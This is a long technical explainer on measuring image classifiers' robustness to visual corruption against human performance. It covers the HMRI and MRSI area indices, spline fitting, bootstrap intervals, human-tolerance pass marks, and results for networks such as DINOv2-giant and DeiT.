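To test whether human answers can be reused for new photographs, Hu and colleagues compared the curve from their full set of images with the curves from two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images. The 83% intervals overlapped for all eight corruptions. But each subset was part of the full set, so the curves were bound to be similar. Comparing two separate halves of the images would have been a stricter check. Hu and colleagues limit reuse to the same task and the same kind of photograph.

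This reduces only the amount of human testing. Networks can perform differently on two kinds of noise that people find equally difficult, so testers still have to run the networks on both.

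## Turning answers into curves and scores

Once people and a classifier have labelled the corrupted images, the tester has two sets of right and wrong answers, with each answer paired with the visual change in its image. Shen and colleagues turn each set into a performance curve, then compare the areas under the two curves.

### From answers to a curve

Shen and colleagues define visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR) as an expectation, which is an average weighted by probability:

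VCR = E over *v* ~ Uniform(0, 1) of P( *γ* | Δ*v*(*x*, *x′*) = *v* )

The inner part is the probability that the classifier passes a test *γ* on a photograph *x* and its damaged copy *x′* when the visual change between them is exactly *v*. The classifier passes the accuracy test if *f*(*x′*) is the correct label, and the consistency test if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*). The outer part averages this probability over all values of *v* from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Because the range has length 1, the average equals the area under the performance curve.

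No test set has enough images with a visual change of exactly 0.3712, so the estimate starts from the rate of correct or consistent answers in each bin:

1. Treat bins with too few images as missing.
2. Fit a smooth curve that never rises, called a monotonic smoothing spline, to the remaining rates.
3. Fix its left end at a known value, which is the accuracy on clean images or, for a network's consistency, 1.
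4. Calculate the area under the curve.

The same steps turn people's answers into the human curve. Shen and colleagues also fix the last bin at a known value but don't say what that value is. Chance, or 1 in 16, would be a natural choice for people's accuracy. They chose 40 bins because that is standard for scoring object detectors, so there is no reason to think 40 is the best number for this task.

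A spline is a chain of simple curves joined at points called knots. He and Ng, in *COBS*, describe software that fits splines with constraints, building on the same earlier method that Shen and colleagues cite. It looks for the curve *g* that minimises

sum of | rate in bin − *g*(*v*) | + *λ* × roughness

Roughness measures how much the curve bends. With *λ* near 0, the curve passes through every point and so fits the noise, and with a very large *λ* it becomes a straight line. The software uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, so a single outlying bin has little influence. The user can also require the curve to fall throughout and to pass through a fixed point.

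The software can choose *λ* itself by minimising

log(average absolute error) + ½ × *p* × log(*n*)/*n*

where *n* is the number of bins and *p* is the number of points the curve passes through exactly. With 40 bins, passing through one more point is worthwhile only if it reduces the average error by about 4.5%. He and Ng warn that the automatic choice can be too small, and advise users to check a plot when it is close to zero.

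In the published pseudocode, Shen and colleagues pass only the rates to the fitting step, not the number of images in each bin, so a bin with 20 images has as much influence as one with 5,000. The current version of the software, which Ng and Maechler (2024) describe in *Package 'cobs'*, also weights points equally by default but accepts other weights. Weighting each bin by its number of images would make better use of the data.

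### Two indices for comparing the curves

Four areas go into the comparison:

- *A*(h) is the area under the human curve, or people's average performance.
- *A*(m) is the area under the model's curve.
- *A*(h>m) is the area between the curves where people are ahead.
- *A*(m>h) is the area between the curves where the model is ahead.

Shen and colleagues combine them into the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI):

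HMRI = 1 − *A*(h>m) / *A*(h)

MRSI = *A*(m>h) / *A*(m)

HMRI is the share of people's area that the model also reaches. MRSI is the share of the model's own area that lies above the human curve. There are three possible outcomes when the curves differ:

| HMRI | MRSI | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | The model is never ahead of people and is behind somewhere |
| 1 | Above 0 | The model is never behind people and is ahead somewhere |
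| Below 1 | Above 0 | Each side is ahead over part of the range |

If the curves are identical, HMRI is 1 and MRSI is 0.

In this invented example, people score 0.95 until the visual change *v* reaches 0.8, and their score then falls in a straight line to 0.05 at *v* = 1. The model scores 0.95 − 0.6*v*.

People's area is 0.8 × 0.95 for the flat part plus 0.2 × 0.50 for the falling part, or 0.86. The model's area is 0.95 − 0.30, or 0.65. The curves cross where

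0.95 − 4.5(*v* − 0.8) = 0.95 − 0.6*v*

which gives *v* = 3.6/3.9, or about 0.923. From there to the end of the scale, the model's lead grows from 0 to 0.30. That region is a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.077 × 0.30, so *A*(m>h) is about 0.0115. The difference between the full areas, 0.21, is people's lead minus the model's, so *A*(h>m) is about 0.2215. Therefore

HMRI = 1 − 0.2215/0.86 = 0.742

MRSI = 0.0115/0.65 = 0.018

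A tester could instead use people as the baseline in ImageNet-C's corruption error. Dividing the model's average error, 0.35, by people's, 0.14, gives 2.5. But this ratio combines the corruption levels where people do better with those where the model does, so it can't show that the model does better on the most corrupted images. Shen and colleagues introduced two indices for this reason.

MRSI is easy to misread and should never be used alone to rank models. A model that classified every image correctly would score only 0.14 in this example, because human accuracy is already high. MRSI can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a second version of the model is identical except that its accuracy never exceeds 65%, even on clean images. Its area falls to 0.575 and its HMRI to 0.655, but its MRSI rises from 0.018 to 0.020, because the area by which it beats people is unchanged and now makes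 up a larger share of its total area.

The two indices can also rank models differently. Shen and colleagues found that, under uniform noise, Tian_DeiT-B had a higher HMRI than Tian_DeiT-S but a lower MRSI.

### The area that both curves share

The area under both curves at once can be calculated in two ways. One is to start with the model's area and remove the part above the human curve. The other is to start with people's area and remove the part above the model's curve. So

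*A*(m) × (1 − MRSI) = *A*(h) × HMRI

In the example, both sides equal about 0.638.

This identity makes it possible to recover a human area that a paper doesn't state. For a standard ResNet-50 under glass blur, Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.468, an HMRI of 0.569 and an MRSI of 0.003. People's average accuracy must then be

0.468 × 0.997 / 0.569 = 0.82

The same table, from a retraining experiment, also gives accuracy under glass blur for the retrained ResNet-50 and for SIN before and after retraining. All three results imply a human area of 0.82 as well. The same calculation gives about 0.84 for median blur and 0.81 for frost. It can also reveal errors, since results for the same corruption should all imply the same human area.

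Knowing the human area makes the indices easier to interpret. For ResNet-50 under glass blur, people's lead is 0.82 × (1 − 0.569) = 0.35, or an average of about 35 percentage points over the range.

### Where a model fails

Two models can have the same HMRI and MRSI and still need completely different repairs. Compare two more invented models with the people in the example:

- Model P scores 0.95 up to a visual change of 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0.05 at 1.
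- Model Q scores 0.80 up to 0.8, then falls in a straight line to 0.05 at 1.

| | Clean accuracy | Area | HMRI | MRSI | Area ÷ clean accuracy | Δ*v* at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.860 | – | – | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Model P | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.843 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Model Q | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.843 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Model P matches people until halfway along the scale, then starts failing much earlier than people do. Model Q is 15 points behind people from the start, but damage begins to affect it only when it begins to affect them. P needs to be more robust to damage, and Q needs to get better at recognising undamaged objects.

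The last column gives a simple way to locate the failure. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* estimated the corruption level at which accuracy reached 50% by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measured points. Dünkel and colleagues recorded failure points for individual images.

Dividing the area by clean accuracy separates P from Q. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, uses a similar score, in which 1 means that average performance on changed images matches performance on unchanged ones. However, a model with low clean accuracy can still score well. A program that guesses at random gets 1 in 16 right whether or not the images are corrupted, so its score is 1.

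Another option is to count only the questions that a model got right before the change. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) does this for vision-language models shown enlarged or padded pictures, and recommends using at least 75 such questions. It separately counts how often a change turns a wrong answer into a right one, since a curve that starts from correct answers can't include those cases. Starting from correct answers avoids rewarding a random guesser, whose right answers would mostly turn wrong on a second try. But each model is then scored on a different set of questions, and a weak model's set may contain mostly easy ones. The method is also hard to apply to people, because no participant sees both versions of a photograph. A tester could instead use photographs whose originals most participants recognised.

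### Credit for guessing

With 16 categories, someone who can't make out the image will still get about 6% of answers right by guessing. HMRI counts this as performance that the model shares with people, so in the first example, a program that guessed at random would have an HMRI of about 0.07.

Researchers who study perception handle this with a psychometric function, a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the share of correct answers. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the standard form:

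share correct = *γ* + (1 − *γ* − *λ*) × *F*

In this formula *γ* is the guess rate, *λ* is the rate of careless errors and *F* runs from 0 to 1 with the strength of the stimulus. (The symbols have nothing to do with the *γ* and *λ* used earlier.) If careless errors are negligible, the corrected accuracy is

(accuracy − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16)

After this correction, the HMRI in the first example falls from 0.742 to about 0.722. The correction is larger for weaker models. With the same human curve, an HMRI of 0.20 would fall to about 0.14.

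Correcting for guessing matters more when there are fewer categories. In the car-spotting experiment by Hu and colleagues, people chose between "car" and "not car", so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A program that guessed on such a task would have an HMRI of at least 0.5 if people never did worse than chance.

The correction assumes that guesses are spread evenly or that every category is equally common. A network that labels every unreadable picture a dog will score better than 1 in 16 on those pictures if more than 1 in 16 of them are dogs. It would therefore help to report the mix of categories in the test set and the labels a model outputs when pictures are unrecognisable.

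### Dips that the smooth curve removes

The fitted curve can only stay level or fall, but real performance sometimes falls and recovers. Suppose a classifier scores 0.60 in the four bins between 0.4 and 0.5 on the scale and 0.90 in the other 36, 20 of which come after the dip. A curve that followed the dip would have to stay low for those 20 bins, so the fit with the smallest total absolute error is flat at 0.90. The reported average is then 0.90 instead of the true 0.87.

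An unsmoothed monotonic fit that minimised squared errors would give 0.90 up to 0.4 and 0.85 afterwards. Its area would be correct, at 0.87, but it would still not show the dip.

Such reversals occur in practice. When Schild and de Melo enlarged pictures without adding detail, several models improved at 1.5 times the original size and got worse at larger sizes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, propose a score for this kind of instability. They published the work as a preprint in 2025 and at the AAAI conference in 2026. They tested vision-language models on 1,200 questions with pictures at 12 resolutions, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer side. The absolute continuous error (ACE) adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring resolutions, whatever their direction:

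ACE = | *a*₂ − *a*₁ | + | *a*₃ − *a*₂ | + … + | *a*₁₂ − *a*₁₁ |

A relative version (RCE) divides this by the model's average accuracy.

ACE also counts steady improvement, which isn't a sign of instability. MiniCPM-o-2.6 never gets worse as resolution rises, yet its ACE is 0.222, which is exactly the difference between its accuracy at the lowest and highest resolutions. Subtracting that net change removes the steady part. Half of the remainder is the total size of the drops:

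| Model | ACE | Net gain | Total of the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.031 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.013 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.019 |

By ACE, mPLUG-Owl3 is the most stable of these four models, but its drops add up to more than those of Gemini or MiniCPM-o.

On a damage curve, accuracy should fall instead, so the tester subtracts the net fall from ACE and halves the result to get the total of the unexpected rises.

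Random noise can easily dominate this measure when there are many bins. If a classifier's true accuracy is the same in all 40 bins and each rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, chance alone produces an ACE of about 0.6. A tester should therefore compare the measured value with values simulated from the smooth curve, using the same number of images per bin. Only a measured value well above the simulated ones is evidence of real dips.

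### How certain the scores are

The scores depend on which photographs and people the study happened to include. Researchers often allow for variation between people but treat the photographs as fixed. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that this is a mistake, because both are samples that researchers want to generalise from. An unusually easy set of frosted photographs can distort a result just as an unusually attentive group of participants can.

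The bootstrap is a practical way to estimate this uncertainty. It draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and checks how much the result changes. To resample both photographs and people, a tester can draw from each separately. Owen showed in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) that this method still gives reasonable estimates when the data are very unbalanced. It works as follows:

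1. Draw as many participants as the study had, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the photographs.
3. Include each answer as many times as its participant and photograph together require.
4. Recalculate the rates in every bin, refit both curves and recalculate HMRI and MRSI.
5. Repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

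*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates the third step. If the resample includes a participant twice and an item three times, that participant's answer to that item appears six times. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gives exactly the right uncertainty for data of this kind. But *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that drawing people and items separately usually makes the intervals only slightly too wide, even when most people have seen only a few of the items. This method therefore suits the crowd experiment, where each participant saw about 16 of many thousands of images. To check whether there are enough repetitions, Hu and colleagues suggest running the procedure with two different random seeds and seeing whether the results are similar.

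All damaged copies of one photograph should stay together in a resample, because a photograph that is hard to recognise will probably be hard in every copy. *EgoIntent* (2026), which compares people and models on 320 short steps from 32 videos, resamples whole videos for the same reason. It also recalculates the gap between people and models within each resample. This keeps the comparison fair if people and a network saw some of the same photographs, because an easy sample helps both.

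Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show how much intervals can change the conclusions. They reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 models with people by resampling the trials and recalculating error consistency each time. Error consistency measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict. The gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. HMRI is a different score, so its intervals may be narrower, but close rankings of models need the same check.

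Noise can also raise MRSI, because it counts only the corruption levels where the model is ahead. Suppose a network is exactly as good as people at every level, with standard errors of 3.6 points for the human rates and 1.4 for the network's. In the unsmoothed data, the network would seem to lead by about 1.5 points on average, counting its deficits as zero. With a human area of 0.86, that gives an MRSI of 0.018, the same as in the first example, where the lead was real. Smoothing reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

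Bootstrapping MRSI can't show whether a model's lead over people is real, because MRSI is never negative. A better test is to choose a range of visual change in advance, such as 0.9 to 1, and calculate a confidence interval for the model's accuracy minus human accuracy. If the whole interval is above zero, the model's lead in that range is probably real.

Comparisons between models need an interval for the difference too. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns that two models can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap. It recommends calculating the difference within each resample, and reports results corrected for multiple comparisons. With 21 networks there are 210 pairs, so about ten pairs would appear different by chance at the usual 5% level even if all the networks were equally good.

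The 83% intervals that Shen and colleagues used to compare human curves aren't a good substitute here. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, explain that checking whether such intervals overlap works for independent estimates with similar standard errors. Estimates for two networks tested on the same images are not independent, and a human curve has a much larger standard error than a network's. If the network's curve were known exactly, the human 83% interval would miss it 17% of the time even when there was no real difference.

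### What to report

The most useful result is a plot of both curves, with the raw rates behind them and the number of images and human answers in each bin. The plot shows where a model fails, and the raw rates reveal any dips. HMRI and MRSI belong next to the plot, along with the human area, both clean accuracies and the bootstrap intervals. Giving HMRI both with and without the correction for guessing also helps.

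The tester should then repeat the calculation with other reasonable settings, such as 20 and 80 bins, half and double the chosen *λ*, and no requirement that the curve always fall. Wide bins blur steep drops, and people's performance often drops steeply near the end of the scale. Narrow bins contain few answers, especially from people.

Even the horizontal position of each rate has a small effect. Plotting it at the lower edge of its bin instead of the middle would shift the curve left and reduce the area for people in the first example by about 0.01. Plotting it at the average visual change of the images in the bin avoids this. If two models swap ranks when any of these settings changes, it is safest to report them as tied.

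## Turning human tolerance into a pass mark

An HMRI of 0.84 means that a model reaches 84% of people's average performance, but a tester still has to decide whether the model is good enough to use. Hu and colleagues designed a pass-or-fail test for this in 2022. Their rule is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either. The tester measures how much image damage people tolerate, then checks whether the model does as well on images within that range as on undamaged ones.

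### The two requirements

The human-tolerated range runs from zero up to a threshold on the visual change scale, Δ*v*. There is one threshold for accuracy, *t*(c), and another for consistency, *t*(p). The first requirement is correctness-preservation:

accuracy on images with Δ*v* ≤ *t*(c) must be at least the accuracy on undamaged images

The second is prediction-preservation:

share of labels kept on images with Δ*v* ≤ *t*(p) must be at least the share kept on the least damaged images

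Hu and colleagues use the mildest 5% of images as the baseline for the second requirement. If they used undamaged images instead, the required share would be 100%, and the model would fail if a single label changed.

A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second, because its accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change.

Both requirements compare the model with itself. A program that answers "not car" to every picture meets both, because damage never changes its answers. A tester therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy on undamaged images.

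### Measuring what people tolerate

About 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". For each of eight corruptions, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and damaged ImageNet photographs and collected five answers per image. That gave 40,000 answers on damaged images and the same number on originals. They then estimated the thresholds for each corruption:

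1. Sort the pairs by visual change into intervals of equal width, and smooth the results.
2. In each interval, run a one-sided binomial test, which calculates how likely such a low score would be if people's true accuracy had not dropped.
3. Find the first interval with a significant drop at the 5% level. The upper end of that interval is *t*(c).
4. Do the same for consistency to get *t*(p).

The paper's formal rule is to stop at the first interval where *p* is at least 0.05, which would normally mean no significant drop. That rule would usually stop at very mild damage, so the published thresholds fit the opposite reading, which is to stop at the first interval where *p* is below 0.05. Taking the upper end of that interval as the threshold includes the interval in the tolerated range, even though people did detectably worse there. A cautious tester could use the lower end.

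| Corruption | ImageNet *t*(c) | ImageNet *t*(p) | CIFAR-10 *t*(c) | CIFAR-10 *t*(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |

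(The paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness on ImageNet, but these are the values in its table.)

Thresholds from one dataset don't apply to another. A frosted photograph with a visual change of 0.71 is within the tolerated range on ImageNet but outside it on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. A tester who used the ImageNet threshold on CIFAR-10 would penalise models for mistakes on images that people also find harder.

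The consistency threshold for contrast on ImageNet is puzzlingly low. It is 0.28, although people's accuracy didn't drop until 0.77, and the consistency threshold is much higher on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. The low value could be a false positive. Even if people's performance never dropped, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant drop. Smoothing the results changes that risk, but the procedure doesn't otherwise correct for repeated testing.

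### The ResNet50 check

Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50 on Gaussian noise with a visual change of up to 0.91. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, with replacement, and added a random amount of noise to each photograph. ResNet50 was right about 99.53% of the clean images and 99.08% of the noisy ones, a shortfall of 0.0045. The standard deviation of the shortfall was 0.0061, so its upper 95% confidence bound is

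0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

A model passes only if this bound is zero or lower, so ResNet50 fails the correctness requirement. It also fails the prediction requirement, where the bound is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

This result fails to show that ResNet50 complies, but it doesn't show that noise made the model worse, because the matching lower bound for accuracy is −0.0055, which would mean a slight improvement. Putting the burden of proof on the model is reasonable when safety is at stake, but a model this accurate has almost no way to pass. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, ResNet50 would have to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would take it above 100%.

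A perfect score on the noisy images would reduce the standard deviation, but probably not by enough. In batches of 200, accuracy on clean images would still have a standard deviation of about 0.0048 if the images were independent. ResNet50 would then need a lead of 0.8 points, but it could gain at most 0.47. Accuracy would vary more in smaller batches.

The problem is that the formula uses the spread between batches as the margin of error. Drawing more batches makes the overall average more certain but doesn't shrink that spread. If all 10,000 draws were different photographs, the standard error of the shortfall would be about 0.0012, and a shortfall of 0.0045 would be clearly significant. ResNet50 would still fail, but this time because the test had detected a small, real loss. The formula also treats the clean and noisy scores as independent, even though each noisy image is made from a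 clean one. Comparing each noisy image with its clean original would usually be more precise.

### No model passed

Hu and colleagues report that none of 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence, though their results table names 14. This did not surprise them, because nobody had trained the models on damage covering the tolerated range. The batch problem may be as important, since every model was over 99% accurate on clean images.

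The estimated accuracy shortfalls ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet and from 0.8 to 8.0 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 7 of the 24 combinations of model and corruption did slightly better than the baseline for consistency, but not by enough to pass.

The two-way task makes these differences look smaller, because a network that mistakes a noisy dog for a teapot still correctly answers "not a car". The mix of images could shrink them further. Only about ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are cars, so if the test photographs came evenly from all categories, a program that never answered "car" would score about 99%. Reporting missed cars and false alarms separately would be much more informative than a single accuracy score.

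### How the rankings changed

Hu and colleagues also ranked the models by how far they fell short and compared this with their ranking on the existing benchmarks. These are three of the seven CIFAR-10 networks under JPEG compression:

| | RLAT | RLATAugMixNoJSD | Gauss50percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy within the tolerated range | 94.4% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
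| Labels kept within the tolerated range | 97.7% | 93.7% | 97.4% |
| Rank on CIFAR-10-C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank on correctness-preservation | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank on prediction-preservation | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The paper's text ranks RLAT at the bottom for JPEG compression, but the table ranks it fifth and first, and a poster by Hu and colleagues matches the table.

But some of these figures are probably wrong. Both thresholds for JPEG compression are 0.60, so accuracy and consistency are measured over the same range of damage. RLAT mislabels 0.7% of clean images, so if it keeps 97.7% of its labels after compression, at least 97.0% of its answers must still be right, not 94.4%. RLATAugMixNoJSD keeps 93.7% of its labels, so it can't be 96.6% accurate unless it was wrong on far more than the reported 0.6% of clean images. Swapping the two networks' figures for labels kept would remove most of the conflict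 and put RLAT last on prediction-preservation. Neither network's change in rank on that requirement is therefore strong evidence.

Another example is a ResNeXt-101 network under Gaussian noise, which ranked first of six on ImageNet-C and on correctness-preservation but fifth on prediction-preservation. It kept 99.7% of its labels, more than any other network, but ranked low because its baseline was 99.8%, while the others had 99.6%. If the baseline came from the mildest 5% of 10,000 images, that difference is a single image.

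RLAT's drop in accuracy rank, described earlier, is more convincing, provided that its 94.4% is one of the correct figures.

### A stricter standard for machines than for people

The human threshold depends on finding a significant drop in accuracy, so an experiment with too few answers can miss a real drop and make the tolerated range too wide. If people are 95% accurate on originals and the 5,000 answers for one corruption are split evenly into 20 intervals of 250, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 4 percentage points. With only 25 answers per interval, the drop would have to be roughly 15 points for the same chance of detection. The drops needed in practice would be somewhat larger, because five answers to the same picture aren't fully independent.

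People could therefore lose a few points of accuracy and still count as unaffected, while a model passes only if the test shows that it lost none. ResNet50's estimated loss of 0.45 points is far smaller than the human experiment could reliably detect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard for machines to match, but keep the standard to make the comparison fair. They suggest that training on images across the tolerated range might help models pass.

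A fairer test would allow humans and classifiers the same loss, such as 2 percentage points. The tolerated range would then end where the human data could no longer rule out a larger loss, so collecting too few human answers would shorten the range instead of widening it. On the published figures, ResNet50 would pass within the current range, because the upper bounds on its loss are 1.45 and 0.85 points.

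Another weakness is that the test averages accuracy over the whole tolerated range, and a margin makes this more serious. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on frosted images up to a visual change of 0.80, then drops to 65% between 0.80 and the threshold of 0.84. If the images are spread evenly, fewer than 5% of them fall between those two values, and the average drops by only 1.4 points. The model could pass with a 2-point margin despite being 30 points less accurate on images that people still recognise. Testing the last part of the range separately would catch this.

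### Pass mark or area score

A pass mark is most useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a supplier's model or release an update. It excludes images on which people do worse, so a model isn't rejected for failing to recognize images that nobody can recognize.

An area score is better than a pass mark for comparing models or tracking progress, because a pass mark doesn't separate models that all fail, although the size of each shortfall helps. The areas that Shen and colleagues measure also include the most heavily corrupted images, where a model may do better than people.

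The two methods can disagree because HMRI compares a model with people, while the pass mark compares it with its own performance on clean images. The invented models P and Q from earlier both had an HMRI of 0.843. If people tolerate a visual change of up to 0.8, Q meets the correctness requirement because its accuracy stays level over that range, although it is always 15 points behind people. P matches people up to 0.5 and then declines, so it fails. An engineer who needs a system at least as good as a person should therefore require a minimum level of accuracy as well as stability.

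### Object detection and later uses

The method grew out of work on object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) used a visibility formula in place of human answers. For one road photograph, the formula rated Gaussian noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 mislabelled a sign as a traffic light. It also detected a car it had missed in the clean photograph, which is an improvement but still inconsistent.

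Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the 2022 requirements to detection by splitting the task in two. Precision is the share of a detector's reported objects that are right, and it can be written as a product:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what was located

If neither factor falls when images are damaged, their product can't fall, so a detector that meets both requirements also meets the combined one. But a detector can meet the combined requirement without meeting both separate ones. If locating falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and naming rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the product rises slightly from 0.720 to 0.722, even though locating got worse.

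People also have to be tested on both parts. *DecompoVision*'s online supplement, *Reliability Requirements*, explains that the team ran separate binomial tests on precision and recall (the share of real objects that someone finds) and kept the smaller tolerated range. The combined requirement uses the smallest threshold among the parts, and each part must also hold at that threshold. The accompanying software, described in *Download DecompoVision*, estimates a separate threshold for each kind of object and corruption.

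The abstract of *DecompoVision* reports tests of 13 detectors. Two had the same average precision at detecting people, 0.39, but differed in how well they met the separate requirements for locating and naming. On a scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, while the other scored 0.81 for locating and 0.73 for naming. Splitting the task this way can also reduce human testing, because instance segmentation, which adds an outline around each object, can reuse the answers on locating and naming. *DecompoVision* estimates that this can cut experiment time by 33%.

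In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) used human tolerance to decide which test images are fair. They reused the CIFAR-10 answers from 2022 and counted a damaged image as valid if most people gave it the same label as its original, which was true of 80.7% of 1,574 pairs. They then compared how well validity was predicted by a VIF threshold tuned on part of the data and by a classifier that combined VIF with 12 other image measures. Across this dataset and one of power-grid photographs, the classifier was 4.6% more accurate on average.

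VIF alone therefore lets through some individual images that people can't recognise and rejects some that they can. Better predictions would still take a lot of human work. Ghobari and colleagues also used the labels they already had to simulate asking people about images the classifier was unsure of. To reach 96% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pairs, people would have had to label almost half of them.

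*PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a simpler limit for testing driver-assistance systems. Three assessors increased each static kind of damage until a person could no longer confidently tell from the image what the driver should do, and the strongest test setting was just below that point. This upper limit is useful for a stress test, but it would be a much harsher pass mark than *t*(c), because people's performance may start to drop long before the scene becomes unreadable.

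## What the continuous tests found

Shen and colleagues found no network that matched people's accuracy over the whole range of visual change. The best networks outperformed people on very noisy images, but people remained well ahead on blurred ones. All the networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

### The networks

The networks differ in design and in how their makers trained them:

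| Training | Networks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs (convolutional networks) | AlexNet, a standard ResNet-50, and seven ResNet-50s trained on photographs with altered textures, noise or other changes | 9 |
| Labelled photographs (vision transformers) | Tian_DeiT-S, Tian_DeiT-B | 2 |
| Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network | Do_50_2_Linf, Liu_Swin-L, Liu_ConvNeXt-L, Singh_ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem | 4 |
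| Hashtagged photographs as well as labelled ones | SWSL_ResNet18, SWSL_ResNeXt101 | 2 |
| Captioned images | CLIP | 1 |
| Mainly unlabelled images | DINOv2-giant | 1 |

Many of the names combine a researcher and a design. Tian_DeiT-B, for example, is a DeiT-B network from Tian's group. The oldest network is AlexNet, from 2012, and the newest are DINOv2-giant, the two Liu networks and the Singh network, all from 2023. DINOv2-giant topped the ImageNet-C leaderboard when Shen and colleagues wrote their paper.

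The table adds up to 19 networks, but the paper's text describes 21: 11 supervised networks, 4 adversarially trained ones, 2 trained with hashtags, 1 CLIP model and 3 vision transformers. The text most likely includes the two DeiT networks twice, as supervised networks and as transformers.

### Gaussian noise

Under Gaussian noise, no network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, so each was less accurate than people at some level of visual change. DINOv2-giant, Tian_DeiT-B and Singh_ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem came closest. These three were more accurate than people only when the visual change was above about 0.85.

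Images at that point are very noisy. In the earlier one-coefficient example of VIF, a visual change of 0.85 corresponds to a noise variance of about 122, more than the signal's variance of 100.

The lead also covers only the last 15% of the scale. Even a 10-point lead throughout that stretch would raise a network's average over the full range by only 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues describe most of the leads they found as tiny, and there are too few human answers to confirm a tiny lead. If the roughly 5,000 answers for one corruption are spread evenly over the scale, about 750 are for images above 0.85, so people's average accuracy there would have a standard error of about 2 points or more.

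The same three networks reached an HMRI of 1 for prediction consistency, and their curves stayed above the human curve over the entire range. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because the human consistency score includes ordinary disagreement between people.

In the published scores for glass blur, the standard ResNet-50 averages 0.468 for accuracy and 0.502 for consistency, a gain of 3.4 points. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, gains 6.3 points. The human averages implied by the indices are 0.82 for accuracy and 0.83 for consistency, a gain of only about one point. Some of this difference is expected, because a network that mislabels more clean images can be consistent on more wrong answers. But the consistency measure also starts every network at 1 and people somewhere lower, which could also contribute to the difference.

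### Closer to people, or further ahead of them

The results for uniform noise were similar. No network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, but the top three did for consistency. Tian_DeiT-B had a higher HMRI than the smaller Tian_DeiT-S, which means its performance was closer to that of people overall. Tian_DeiT-S had a higher MRSI because it exceeded human performance by more.

This can happen because people and networks lead on different parts of the scale. DeiT-B was the more accurate of the two up to a visual change of about 0.8, where people still do well. Beyond that point human accuracy falls, and DeiT-B's accuracy fell quickly too, while DeiT-S held up better. The invented figures below show the effect. Each curve is flat up to 0.8 and then falls in a straight line:

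| | Accuracy up to 0.8 | Accuracy at 1 | HMRI | MRSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 5% | – | – |
| Larger network | 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| Smaller network | 82% | 32% | 0.87 | 0.024 |

The larger network is only 5 points behind people over most of the scale, so its HMRI is high. But it hardly ever beats them, because its accuracy collapses at almost the same corruption level as theirs. The smaller network is 13 points behind over most of the scale but 27 points ahead at the end.

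The larger network would be the better choice for most uses. The smaller one would make sense only if a large share of the images were so noisy that people struggled with them too.

### Noises that look alike to people

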